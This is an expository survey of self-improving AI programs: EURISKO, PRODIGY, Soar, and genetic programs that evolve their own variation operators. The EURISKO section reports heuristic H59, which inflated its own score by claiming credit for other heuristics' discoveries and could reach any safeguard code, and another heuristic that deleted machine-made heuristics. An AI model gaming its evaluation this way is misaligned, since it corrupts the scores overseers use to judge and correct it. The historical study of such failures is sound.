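A function with two inputs has a slot for each. EURISKO applied R22 to those slots and got R7, the heuristic that if an interesting function takes two inputs of the same type, it is worth studying what happens when both inputs are the same. R7 proved useful in several fields. R22 also produced a heuristic about functions that return their own input and another about functions whose inputs and outputs are of the same type.

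| Field | What R7 made coincide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory | The two inputs of intersection | A set intersected with itself stays the same |
| Number theory | The two inputs of multiplication | Squaring |
| Programming | An optimizing compiler and the program it compiles | Probably a faster compiler |
| Fleet design | Warships and the fuel ships held in reserve | Damaged ships could trade places with reserves that could fight |
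| Chip design | The controls of two neighbouring gates | One piece of metal that operates the gate above it and the gate below |

Lenat does not always separate the program's contribution from his own. AM had already followed R7's reasoning in set theory, so EURISKO's R7 was at least partly a rediscovery. He writes that in fleet design R7 "caused us to consider" using warships as fuel ships. R7 also fits a design for fighters that needed no carrier, but EURISKO first found that design more or less by accident and failed to rate it highly.

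EURISKO's mistakes could also lead to new heuristics. A heuristic named H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic proposed generalizing it. H12's quick relevance test required several conditions to hold together, and EURISKO loosened it by changing AND to OR. The new version passed its quick test much more often but was relevant no more often than before, so EURISKO eliminated it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One ruled out replacing AND with OR in any condition of a heuristic, another ruled out generalizing the quick test at all, and another ruled out changing the main connective in any slot.

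Most of these were bound to be too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it did. The first heuristic and a variant of the second became permanent. Both improve the part of the system that makes heuristics, which is what strong self-improvement requires, but only very slightly.

### How EURISKO kept its stock down

Lenat calls the creation and modification of heuristics "potentially explosive" and concludes that it must be rare. In practice it was rare. In mathematics, EURISKO started with about 200 concepts and evaluated another thousand in about 500 hours. It rated 200 of the new concepts interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot.

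EURISKO spent about a quarter of its time in this field trying to make heuristics and slots. If that share held for the 500 hours, each of the 18 took about seven hours. None of the heuristics was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory, which Lenat thought might be because people had already explored those subjects thoroughly.

Many new concepts were duplicates. Each unit listed the slots that defined it, and EURISKO looked for duplicates by comparing those slots with the ones in existing units. The comparison ignored the order of conditions joined by AND, and could test whether two procedures were the same by running both on sample inputs. Lenat found that this worked well enough in practice, although it could not catch every duplicate. One heuristic checked whether a supposed generalization differed from the original. This check was most useful when the original was itself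 a heuristic, because a surprising fraction of EURISKO's attempts to generalize heuristics made no noticeable change.

Concepts that were new but not useful lost Worth and came up less often. Neither paper gives a score at which EURISKO removed a unit, and only individual removals are known. One was the removal of R26, a heuristic that could create useful concepts but took a great deal of computing time. When EURISKO applied R26 to R26, it produced a version that first checked whether there was plenty of time. The new version gained Worth while the original lost it, and EURISKO eventually archived the original. Lenat does not explain how archiving worked or whether EURISKO ever restored anything.

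Lenat and two colleagues, Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, made the largest merge themselves, condensing most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50 for EURISKO.

People also did much of the daily pruning. While working on fleet design, Lenat ran the program overnight and reviewed the results each morning. He removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded "those he understood and liked". This probably kept the stock readable as well as small, since heuristics he could not understand got no such reward. It also means that the record of EURISKO's growth does not show what the program would have done alone.

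### The heuristic that took credit and the one that deleted itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not see what made it so valuable. When they monitored it, they found that whenever another part of the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's slightly different account, the heuristic searched for concepts of high Worth and entered itself as their creator.

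EURISKO judged heuristics partly by what they had discovered, so H59 could raise its score without discovering anything. Lenat found this type of fault particularly difficult to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally stopped them from changing a small "meta-level" of code. This also limited the program's ability to improve itself, because heuristics could no longer improve the protected code.

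Another heuristic directed EURISKO to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. It came out of what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment". EURISKO had made this heuristic too, and by luck it was one of the first the program eliminated. Lenat reports no other repair. If EURISKO had deleted heuristics in a different order, it could have lost many useful ones first. Protecting the scoring code would probably not have helped, since deleting heuristics was a normal part of the program's work.

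Other forms of self-modification did worse. EURISKO could in principle rewrite the loop that chose its tasks, but this "always resulted in bugs". It could also edit some of its own Lisp functions. It learned that the equality test EQ was faster than EQUAL and substituted it throughout its code. This occasionally helped, but most of the substitutions were errors because EQ is also stricter. Greiner (1981), one of Lenat's collaborators, admits in the unpublished *Overview of EURISKO* that users still made almost all the significant changes to the system at the time. The file dates from March 1981, a few months before EURISKO's best-known success.

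### The Traveller tournaments

Trillion Credit Squadron was a tournament version of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and each ship required about 50 design decisions. Fleet design decided most battles, so EURISKO could do the important work beforehand. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. The unit for the energy gun dates from 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament.

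He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO changed the design, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these into candidate rules and checked them against earlier battles. If several rules survived, it designed new fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles with them. At first it changed the designs at random, but it soon used the rules it had learned to choose the changes. Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles.

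The fleet that Lenat entered at San Mateo, California, had 96 ships, most of them slow, with heavy armour and many small weapons. According to *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction from the published fleet list, 89 of the ships were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap to build. In a typical battle, the first exchange destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and about 5 of the opponent's 20. After the fourth, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

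EURISKO also exploited gaps in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

In one simulation, a fleet had lost everything except a small, agile lifeboat that no enemy weapon could hit. EURISKO turned this into a rule to include such a ship, and then found a slow ship with one enormous gun that could destroy the lifeboat. In the final, Lenat faced a fleet much like his own but without these special ships. When he pointed out that he could leave his agile ship in front, withdraw the rest for repairs and restart the battle as often as necessary, his opponent surrendered.

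The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and banned repairs during battle. Johnson reports that they released the final rules only about a week before the tournament, which in the first year would have been too late for EURISKO to find a winning design. But some of what it had learned still applied, including a heuristic that the right decision in this game is usually close to an extreme but not at it. The new fleet was fast, had no armour, and also won. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stayed away.

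The second win is better evidence of cumulative growth than the first, because heuristics from one problem apparently shortened the work on the next. But Lenat had also gained a year's experience with the game, which could explain some of the time saved.

### How much of the win was EURISKO's

Lenat divided the credit for the 1981 win "about 60/40%" in his own favour and said that neither he nor the program could have won alone. He credited EURISKO with all the innovative designs. His part included recognizing the value of some of those designs and removing faulty rules that would have wasted much time.

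A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a LessWrong post, thinks that even 40% of the credit is probably too much for EURISKO, because Lenat was trying to promote the program. The post suggests that the win may reveal more about the game than about EURISKO, and that any program able to simulate many battles might have found a winning fleet. The 1981 runner-up reached a similar design with no known help from EURISKO, which gives this view some support.

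Computing power alone, however, did not lead everyone to the winning design. The game's designers had built a detailed mathematical model of the game, and their computer runs favoured about twenty huge ships, which was close to EURISKO's starting point. Lenat also ran EURISKO on simulated biological evolution, where progress was almost zero with random mutations and rapid when heuristics guided them. But he reports no such comparison for fleet design, so it is hard to say how much the heuristics added to plain trial and error. They probably helped, if only because each battle took 2 to 30 minutes and the number of possible fleets was immense.

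The tournament was also smaller than its reputation suggests. Lenat wrote that the win made EURISKO the top-ranking player in the United States, but *Note to Self* lists three separate tournaments in 1981, each with its own winner and no play-off between them. Its author still thinks EURISKO's fleet would have beaten the other two winners, whose designs were conventional.

In *Eurisko and TCS*, a forum thread started by a player named Pete, some players dispute whether the fleet was legal. One objects that it met the requirement for long-distance travel only by using disposable fuel tanks. Another quotes the published rules and concludes that the fleet complied, but thinks the tanks were Lenat's idea, not the program's. Nobody in the thread could find the 1982 fleet, so outsiders cannot examine the second win in the same way.

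### The recovered source code

EURISKO needed a large amount of hand-entered knowledge for every new field. According to LessWrong, this led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to build a huge database of common-sense facts. He did not release EURISKO's code, and in later decades he said he had kept no copy. Some people came to doubt that the program had worked as advertised, and one commenter on *Let's reimplement EURISKO* found it "extremely difficult to believe".

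Lenat died in August 2023. That November a programmer searched for file names that Lenat had printed in his thesis, and found AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller in a public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files had been behind a password until Lenat's death. The EURISKO code looked as if it might be complete. Another programmer then got it running "with almost no changes" in Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system that Lenat had used.

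This shows that a working program existed, but not how good it was. seveno4's *EURISKO* provides the code and instructions for running it, but no results. The Traveller files were less organized than the thesis version of AM, and when *Eurisko lives* appeared on a Traveller forum the year after Lenat's death, the people working on the code had promised to release them later. Even with the complete files, a rerun could not exactly reproduce the 1981 result without a record of what Lenat removed and rewarded each morning, but it could show how the program performs without him.

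## PRODIGY and Soar: learned rules that slowed the learner down

EURISKO's scores took account of the computing time a heuristic had wasted, but Lenat gave no formula for them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University needed one in the late 1980s, because two of their programs, PRODIGY and Soar, could become slower as they learned rules from the problems they solved. The rules were usually correct, but checking whether they applied could take longer than the search they saved. This became known as the utility problem.

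### How a program learns a rule from one solution

PRODIGY was a planner. It took a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searched for a sequence of actions that reached the goal. It learned through explanation-based learning, in which a program proves why a choice succeeded or failed in one example and keeps only the facts the proof relied on.

Suppose blocks A, B and C stand on a table, and a robot arm that lifts one block at a time has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. If the planner puts A on B first, the arm has to take A off before it can lift B, and the tower takes four moves instead of two. The proof that this order fails relies only on B having to move after A is on it, so the program drops other facts, such as the colour of the blocks and what else is on the table. It then replaces the names with variables and gets a general rule: if one goal is to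 put *x* on *y* and another is to put *y* on *z*, put *y* on *z* first.

This is a control rule, which guides the choice among actions the planner already has. The program could instead store "put *y* on *z*, then put *x* on *y*" as a single new action, a macro-operator. STRIPS, the planner for the robot Shakey, stored generalized plans this way as early as 1972, under the name MACROPS. (Planning researchers use "operator" only for actions, but in the wider sense control rules are operators too.) Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of a book by PRODIGY's developer Steven Minton, treats control rules and macros as complementary, because control rules reduce the number of options at each step and macros reduce the number of steps.

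Neither kind gives the planner new knowledge about the world, since both follow from what it already knew about its actions. *Explanation-Based Learning*, a set of course slides from the University of Minnesota Duluth, notes that with unlimited time the program could already solve everything it will be able to solve after learning. But time is limited in practice, and a faster program can finish problems it would otherwise have abandoned.

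### Minton's formula

PRODIGY had to check the conditions of its control rules whenever it made a decision, including all the times when a rule turned out not to apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated the principle that the total benefit of applying such knowledge must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Most earlier systems did not measure either quantity. As Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, explains, PRODIGY measured both, and it scored each rule by this formula:

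utility = (average savings × frequency of application) − average match cost

Frequency of application is the fraction of checks in which the rule's conditions hold, and match cost is the time a check takes. PRODIGY discarded any rule with negative utility.

The table shows this calculation for two invented rules, one about the order for stacking blocks and one about a rare dead end that wastes a lot of search time.

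| | Stacking rule | Dead-end rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average savings | 200 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Frequency of application | 5% | 0.5% |
| Savings × frequency | 10 ms | 5 ms |
| Average match cost | 2 ms | 8 ms |
| Utility per check | +8 ms | −3 ms |
| Effect over 10,000 checks | 80 seconds saved | 30 seconds lost |

The dead-end rule saves five times as much time when it applies, but the planner should still discard it. It would be worth keeping if its conditions took 4 ms to match instead of 8 ms. PRODIGY therefore tried to simplify each new rule's conditions before evaluating it, a stage Minton called compression. Zito-Wolf reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated.

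The formula simplifies by treating utility as a property of a single rule. *COMPOSER*, a paper on a later program built to correct PRODIGY's weaknesses, defines utility as the change a rule makes to a particular planner, including the rules that planner already has. Suppose two rules prevent the same dead end, and either alone would save a net 8 ms per check. Once the planner has one of them, the other saves nothing and adds 2 ms. If a filter tested each rule with the other present, both would appear useless, and removing both at once would lose the whole benefit.

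Zito-Wolf describes a related error in PRODIGY, which could credit poor rules with some of the savings that good rules had produced, making the good ones look worse than they were. H59 in EURISKO also got credit for other heuristics' work, but it did so by tampering with the scores, which no rule in PRODIGY had to do.

### What PRODIGY gained

Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred randomly generated problems in three simple domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. PRODIGY first learned rules from selected training problems, then measured the rules' utility on further problems, and was finally tested on problems of increasing difficulty. By Zito-Wolf's account, the learned rules made it two to three times as fast, close to the speedup from hand-written rules. Both the compression and the utility filter were critical to this result.

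Control rules also did better than macros in two of the three domains. The comparison was somewhat unfair to macros, because PRODIGY had to express each macro as a series of preferences, which added a decision at every step.

People still did part of the selection. PRODIGY learned poor, over-specific rules from complicated examples, so Minton ordered the training problems from easy to hard. Zito-Wolf was also disappointed by how the speedup scaled. Rules that cut the number of options at each step should give a larger speedup as problems grow, but the published results mostly showed a constant-factor improvement.

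*Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 1994) gives detailed times for a later run on Minton's problem sets, each with about 100 problems. The planner had a limit of 150 seconds per problem. The table shows total computing time in seconds, with the number of unsolved problems in brackets.

| Domain | No control rules | Rules learned and filtered by PRODIGY | Rules from STATIC | Rules written by people |
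|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 2,182 (12) | 139 (0) | 47 (0) | 46 (0) |
| Robot and rooms | 4,347 (18) | 292 (0) | 226 (0) | 193 (0) |
| Scheduling | 4,391 (23) | 1,262 (6) | 685 (1) | 948 (4) |

Learning cut the totals by a factor of 3.5 to 16, more than in Minton's experiments. The time limit probably explains some of the difference. In the blocks domain, the 12 unsolved problems account for 1,800 of the 2,182 seconds without control rules, and they might have taken far longer if the planner had kept running.

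Of the systems compared, STATIC raises the most doubt about PRODIGY's need to learn from experience. It wrote its control rules by analysing the definitions of the actions, without solving any training problems, and its totals were lower than PRODIGY's in all three domains. Much of what PRODIGY learned from experience could evidently be derived from those definitions.

Oren Etzioni, who wrote STATIC, argued in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that PRODIGY's method succeeds only where it can find nonrecursive explanations, in which no step contains another instance of itself. To clear a block at the bottom of a tower, for example, the planner must first clear the block above it, which may mean clearing the one above that. An explanation based on a tower of three blocks yields a rule for towers of three, so a tower of four needs another rule. The stock fills with special cases of a principle that the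 planner already has in a shorter form. *The Utility of EBL in Recursive Domain Theories* (1990) similarly concluded that recursive macros are not worth making without very strong assumptions about which problems will come next.

### How the test conditions can create a slowdown

The reported slowdowns also depended on how researchers measured them. *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL* (Segre, Elkan and Russell, 1991) illustrates this with invented times for five problems. With a limit of one second per problem, a program that learns takes 19% more total time than one that doesn't, but with a limit of three seconds it takes almost 20% less. Under the longer limit, the learner solves the hardest problem in just over a second, while the other program uses all three seconds without solving it.

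Leaving out the unsolved problems doesn't fix the comparison, because learning helps most on those problems. In the same example, comparing only the problems that both programs solve makes the learner look more than 60% slower.

Segre and colleagues also varied how the program looks up its rules, which alone determines whether learning helps or hurts in this example. With a limit of two seconds, the program without learning needs 3.5 seconds for the five problems. The learner needs 2.8 seconds if finding the relevant rules takes the same time however many there are, and 3.6 seconds if each added rule makes every look-up a little longer.

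### Soar's expensive chunks

*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes a different way of learning. When Soar's rules do not determine what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and takes on the subgoal of resolving it. In the tower problem, an impasse occurs if the arm can move either A or B and Soar has no rule for choosing between them. Soar can then simulate both moves and find that B should go first. Chunking saves this result as a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's conditions are the facts that the reasoning in the subgoal relied on, and its action is the result. When a similar situation comes up, the chunk applies immediately and there is no impasse.

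Soar had no equivalent of Minton's filter. It automatically created chunks when it resolved impasses, and it kept them all. In 1990 chunking was its only learning mechanism. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the current version, which still has chunking, alongside reinforcement learning and separate long-term memories for facts and past events.

Chunks reliably reduced the number of steps Soar needed, but *Some Chunks Are Expensive* (Tambe and Newell, 1988) found that certain chunks made each step much slower. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) showed that the total run time could become much longer as a result, and analysed why.

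One task was to find a path between two points on a grid. With good control rules, Soar heads straight for the destination, and a path of six moves takes about six steps. The chunk it learns leaves out the control rules, which makes it more general. Its conditions are roughly that some point is next to the start, another is next to that one, and so on for six moves until the destination. The chunk replaces the six steps with one, but that step can involve a much larger search, because Soar may have to follow every chain of six moves from the start to check the conditions. If each point has four neighbours, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 such chains, and for ten moves there are over a million.

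A utility filter can discard a chunk like this after measuring it, but the next chunk may be just as bad. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* notes that none of the usual ways of making or selecting faster rules can guarantee that using a learned rule will take less computation than solving the original problem did.

Tambe and colleagues guaranteed a limit on matching work by restricting the notation. Each label on a point could have only one value, so a point's four "neighbours" became one northern neighbour, one eastern neighbour and so on. A chunk then has to specify a direction for every move, which leaves only one chain to check. This makes chunks less general, because a chunk for three moves north and three moves east is no use for a path that turns west. In the worst case, Soar would need thousands of these fast chunks to cover the same paths as the one slow chunk.

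Other work on Soar kept the notation and changed chunking. The researchers broke the process into stages, identified the ones that made rules slow to match, and altered them. After these changes, Soar was consistently faster after learning than before in the domains they tested.

A learned rule can also hide a better solution, as Tambe and Rosenbloom describe in *On the Masking Effect*. A robot that has learned a long route to a destination may follow it at once and never find a shorter one that its original search would have produced. Minton's formula cannot detect this because it measures the time saved in search, not the quality of the plan. A rule that masks better solutions may even score very well, because it applies often and ends the search early.

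### Matching a hundred thousand rules

Even when each rule is quick to check, having a great many of them can still slow the system down. *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (Doorenbos, 1995) addresses this problem. Soar uses Rete, an algorithm Charles Forgy published in 1982, to find the rules that apply. Rete compiles the conditions of all the rules into one network. If a thousand rules begin with the condition that the robot arm is empty, the network can test that condition once for all of them. Rete also stores partial matches, so when a fact changes, it redoes only the work that depends on that fact.

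This didn't keep Rete fast in programs that learned, because a change to one fact affected more rules as the total grew. Doorenbos found that much of the extra work could not produce a match. Suppose a rule requires an empty arm and a red block, and there is no red block. Every time the arm becomes empty, standard Rete goes to the place in the network where the two conditions meet and finds nothing to combine. Doorenbos's version, Rete/UL (for "unlinking"), disconnects that place until a red block appears. In his tests on programs that had learned 100,000 rules or more, it greatly reduced the growth in matching time.

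So the matching software caused part of the slowdown that researchers had attributed to learning, and a rule's utility can change even if the rule stays the same. If a better matcher cut the dead-end rule's matching time from 8 ms to 2 ms, its utility would rise from −3 ms to +3 ms. This is a reason to archive such a rule instead of erasing it.

Rete/UL helps much less with a rule like the original grid chunk, because the rule's conditions match in thousands of ways and there is little to disconnect. A faster matcher also does nothing about masking.

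### Filters and forgetting

In 1988 Shaul Markovitch and Paul Scott reported that a path-finding program could improve by deleting some of its learned macros, even if it chose them at random. In *Information Filtering* (1993), they proposed a general scheme for dealing with harmful knowledge, meaning knowledge whose removal would make a system perform better, and identified five points at which a system can filter what it learns. The examples in the table come from PRODIGY, its successors, and Markovitch and Scott's own program.

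| Filter | What it selects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | The problems the system trains on | Minton's easy problems first |
| Attention | The parts of a solution it learns from | PRODIGY's heuristics for picking informative decisions |
| Acquisition | The new rules it adds | COMPOSER's requirement that a rule very probably helps |
| Retention | The stored rules it keeps | PRODIGY's removal of rules with negative utility |
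| Utilization | The stored rules it consults on a given problem | LASSY's block on certain lemmas |

Markovitch and Scott wrote LASSY to speed up Prolog, a programming language that runs programs by proving goals. LASSY stored results it had proved as lemmas to avoid repeating the proofs. But many subgoals in a Prolog program turn out to be unprovable, and trying lemmas on them only delays the failure. Markovitch and Scott therefore had LASSY ignore its lemmas whenever a subgoal was likely to fail, rather than delete lemmas that might still be useful elsewhere.

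A utilization filter leaves the stock intact and is easy to reverse, but it doesn't save storage. Researchers also tried making Soar forget any learned rule that had gone unused for a set time. That saves storage, but long disuse is weak evidence that a rule is worthless, because the rule may belong to a task the system hasn't faced lately.

In 2012 Nate Derbinsky and John Laird added a second condition. Their policy removed a learned rule only if it had been used little and Soar could probably reconstruct it. They measured use with an activation score taken from psychological models of memory, in which each past use counts for less as time passes. In the usual form of the score, a use *t* steps ago contributes 1/√*t*. Ten uses, each 10,000 steps ago, add up to 0.1, while a single use 25 steps ago contributes 0.2. A thousand steps later, the ten uses still add up to about 0.095, but the single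 use contributes only about 0.03. A rule that was used regularly therefore outlasts one that was used only once.

The deletion policy was tested on Soar agents that played Liar's Dice, a game in which players bid on dice they can't all see. The agents created rules for particular situations through chunking, then used reinforcement learning to adjust how strongly each rule favoured an action. Chunking could recreate a deleted rule, but not the adjustments, which came from games the agent had already played. The policy therefore kept any rule that reinforcement learning had adjusted. Agents using the policy needed less memory and played about as well as agents that kept every rule.

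### When deletion is safe

A system can safely delete a learned rule only if it still has, or can relearn, everything it used to learn the rule. Soar can relearn the chunk about stacking B first as long as it knows what the arm's actions do. Even if one chunk helped produce another, Soar can delete both and relearn them in order. But if it also deleted its original knowledge of the actions because the chunks had made it unnecessary, it could not relearn either chunk. Derbinsky and Laird avoided this by removing only learned rules.

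This is also why random deletion could work for Markovitch and Scott. Their program's macros were shortcuts, and deleting them left the basic moves in place. In case-based reasoning, a program solves a problem by adapting the solution to an earlier one, and the stored cases may be its only knowledge of how to solve some problems. Deleting cases at random can therefore leave the program unable to solve those problems.

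The system must also be able to encounter the situation that produced the rule again, or simulate it. Soar can simulate moving a block at any time, but it can't rerun a conversation or a game against an opponent who has left.

Relearning takes time as well. Suppose a rule takes 2 ms to check at every decision, and the system won't need it for another 10,000 decisions. Keeping it active until then adds 20 seconds of checking. If Soar can relearn the rule in 5 seconds, deleting it saves 15 seconds overall. But those 5 seconds come when the system needs the rule, and a robot about to hit a wall may not have that long. Archiving the rule avoids both delays if retrieval is quick, although a relearned rule would better fit the current stock.

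For self-building operators, testing may be the slowest part of relearning. EURISKO's R22 could presumably write R7 again by repeating the step that first produced it. But R22 wrote other heuristics in the same way, and EURISKO would have to test them all again to identify the useful ones. If EURISKO did spend about seven hours on each useful heuristic, most of that time probably went into candidates that failed. A system that deletes such an operator would do well to archive the operator's test record, even if it can easily rebuild the operator.

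## Genetic programs that evolve their own variation operators

PRODIGY and Soar learned new rules, but their methods for making rules stayed as researchers had written them. Some researchers in genetic programming have tried to let the method change too. Genetic programming starts with a population of random computer programs, runs each one on test cases and gives it a fitness score. Programs with high scores are more likely to become parents, and altered versions of the parents make up the next generation. The cycle repeats until a program solves the problem or time runs out.

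Variation operators make the alterations. Most systems represent a program as a tree, so *x*² + 3 has a plus sign at the top and branches for *x*² and 3. Mutation replaces a random branch with a new random one. Crossover replaces a random branch with one from another program, so the 3 might become *x* − 1.

Variation operators make new programs from existing ones, so they are self-building operators, and the population of programs is the stock. In ordinary genetic programming, people write these operators, largely by guesswork, and the operators never work on themselves. The computer scientist Lee Spector wrote in *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (2010), "We have very little clue about the best way to generate offspring." But variation operators are also programs, so genetic programming can in principle evolve them too.

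### Schmidhuber's meta-levels

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying genetic programming to itself in his Munich diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a section of the thesis in which one level evolved better methods of evolving programs, with another level above that, and so on.

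Schmidhuber named EURISKO as one of the inspirations for his thesis. He reported a few experiments with a small language that could extend itself, but wrote that they showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers available to him were far too weak.

Evolving variation methods takes a great deal of computing time if testing each method means running a whole evolution with it. If testing a program takes one second, a run of 100 programs over 50 generations takes 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Evolving the variation methods on the same scale takes 5,000 such runs, or 289 days. Adding another level, to evolve the methods that vary those methods, would take nearly 4,000 years.

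### Edmonds's second population

Evolving the operators and the solutions in the same run takes less computation. In *Meta-Genetic Programming*, Edmonds (2001) kept two populations of trees, one of candidate solutions and one of variation operators. An operator received two programs, each with a random point marked, and returned a new program. Its building blocks could move a marked point, cut a tree there, or substitute part of one tree into the other. Three of these blocks were enough to perform half of an ordinary crossover.

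The first trials failed because the operators destroyed the variety in the population. To investigate, Edmonds applied 200 random operators to 10,000 random programs. Average fitness rose slightly, from 4.01 to 4.06, but its standard deviation fell from 0.64 to 0.58, and the programs became shallower. Operators equivalent to half a crossover lowered average fitness by about 2% but preserved variety well. Edmonds concluded that an operator's average effect may matter less than whether it occasionally produces a much better program. This is a problem for any evaluator that judges operators by their average results over a short period.

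Edmonds removed the building blocks that most reduced variety. He still scored operators by the average proportional change in fitness they caused. An operator that merely copied its input scored exactly 1, while most operators that changed anything scored less, so copying operators would have taken over. To prevent this, he heavily discounted their scores.

Edmonds tested the system on a small logic problem: deciding whether an even number of four inputs are true. The best of six runs with evolved operators found a perfect solution after 36 generations and 1,050 minutes. The best of six ordinary runs took 93 generations and 2,380 minutes. He describes these runs as typical, but they cover only one problem. The two versions also selected parents differently, so the evolved operators may not account for the whole difference.

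The operators that acted on the population of operators were fixed, with nine copies of the half-crossover and one operator that copied. A better operator therefore never improved the process that made operators. Edmonds suggested letting a population of operators act on itself, though he doubted that the same operators would be best for varying both operators and candidate solutions. *Evolving Evolutionary Algorithms with Patterns* (2021) notes that Edmonds's system and several similar ones all left the surrounding evolutionary algorithm unchanged. It also describes experiments in which researchers evolved whole evolutionary algorithms, which performed about as well as standard ones and sometimes better.

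### Programs that build their own offspring

In Spector's autoconstructive evolution, each program tries to solve the problem and also contains the code that builds its children, so there is no separate population of operators. A program that solves the problem well but builds poor children soon has no descendants, so selection acts on both abilities.

Spector designed a programming language, Push, partly so that programs could evolve their own variation operators. Push keeps a separate stack for each type of data, including code. An instruction takes its arguments from the tops of the stacks, and does nothing if any are missing. A randomly altered program will therefore still run, though it may not do anything useful.

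The early system Pushpop was promising as a study of evolution. *Evolving Evolutionary Algorithms using Linear Genetic Programming* (2021) quotes the 2002 finding that a population usually "quickly achieves reproductive competence and soon thereafter improves in fitness". But Pushpop solved only simple problems, such as recovering the formula 5*x*² + *x* − 2 from data. Its programs could also use one another's code to compute their answers, which often made solutions hard to understand.

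*Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) introduced a stronger system called AutoDoG. Each program in it is translated from a genome, which is a list of instructions. To make a child, AutoDoG selects two parents and runs one of them with access to both genomes. The running parent can copy, delete, duplicate or randomize genes, and the result is the child's genome. During this run, the instructions that read the problem's input do nothing. Random numbers are available only during this run, so a program can vary its children at random without giving random answers to the problem.

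AutoDoG selects parents in a way that preserves variety. It shuffles the test cases, keeps only the programs that do best on the first case, then keeps the best of those on the next, and so on until one program is left or the cases run out. A program that does well on a few difficult cases can therefore become a parent even if its total score is poor.

The main test problem was to print text with every space changed to a line break and count the non-space characters. AutoDoG solved it in 5 to 10% of runs, compared with about 50% for the best earlier work with hand-written operators. A year later, *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution* (Spector and Moscovici, 2017) reported much better results.

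| Problem | Evolved operators, 2016 | Evolved operators, 2017 | Hand-written operators, as of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Space With Newline | 5–10% | 75% within 300 generations | Up to about 95% within 300 generations |
| String Differences | – | 3 solutions found | No solution found |

The 75% comes from 20 runs, all of which had succeeded by generation 628. Spector and Moscovici say that this rivals ordinary genetic programming, although the best hand-written configuration did better. The result on String Differences is more striking, since researchers had tried many configurations without autoconstruction. But three solutions without a success rate are weak evidence, and Spector and Moscovici call the new results preliminary in their abstract.

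People also contributed some of the improvement. The 2017 version supplied instructions for mutating or crossing whole genomes, so a program could assemble its reproductive method from operators that researchers had already designed. It also deleted genes at random from every new child, at a default rate of 10%, a process Spector and Moscovici call "entropy". A lineage that failed to replace the lost genes would eventually disappear.

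The first program to solve String Differences made its children by adding genes at a rate of 9.2%. On average, a genome of 100 genes would grow to about 109 before deletions shrank it to about 98, so the evolved rate nearly balanced the losses. Later versions of the ordinary system, PushGP, use a hand-written operator that both adds and deletes genes. *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis* (2024) keeps that operator and lets only its rate adapt. These benchmark problems come from introductory programming textbooks, and current language models routinely solve such exercises.

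### Guards against copying

In an autoconstructive system, a program that makes exact copies of itself can end evolution. If it is reasonably good at the problem, its descendants fill the population, and none of them can produce anything new. Autoconstructive systems have excluded clones from the population rather than mutating them from outside, because outside mutation would remove the need for programs to evolve ways of varying their children.

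AutoDoG has a stricter rule. Before a child joins the population, the system runs the child several times, using the child as its own mate, to produce temporary offspring. These must differ from the child and from one another, and they must not all differ from the child by the same amount. If the child fails, the system tests a new random program instead. If that fails too, the system adds an empty genome to the population.

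The rule had an unexpected benefit in the one successful run that Spector and colleagues examine in detail. A random replacement from generation 91 became the ancestor of the lineage that solved the problem. Programs in this run also reproduced in very different ways. Half of all children differed from their parents by fewer than 20 edits, but some differed by nearly 2,500. In a comparable run with hand-written operators, the differences stayed below about 200. Spector and colleagues think the methods of variation were themselves evolving, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

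Spector and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test does not ensure descendants will differ in how they vary their own offspring, which the evolution of variation requires. For example, a program could pass each time by inserting a random number of useless genes into every child, while its method of reproduction stayed the same.

### Bloat

Genetic programs also tend to grow without a matching gain in fitness, which researchers call bloat. In many runs the average program stays about the same size for some generations and then grows rapidly. Bloated programs take longer to run, are harder to understand and may do worse on new cases.

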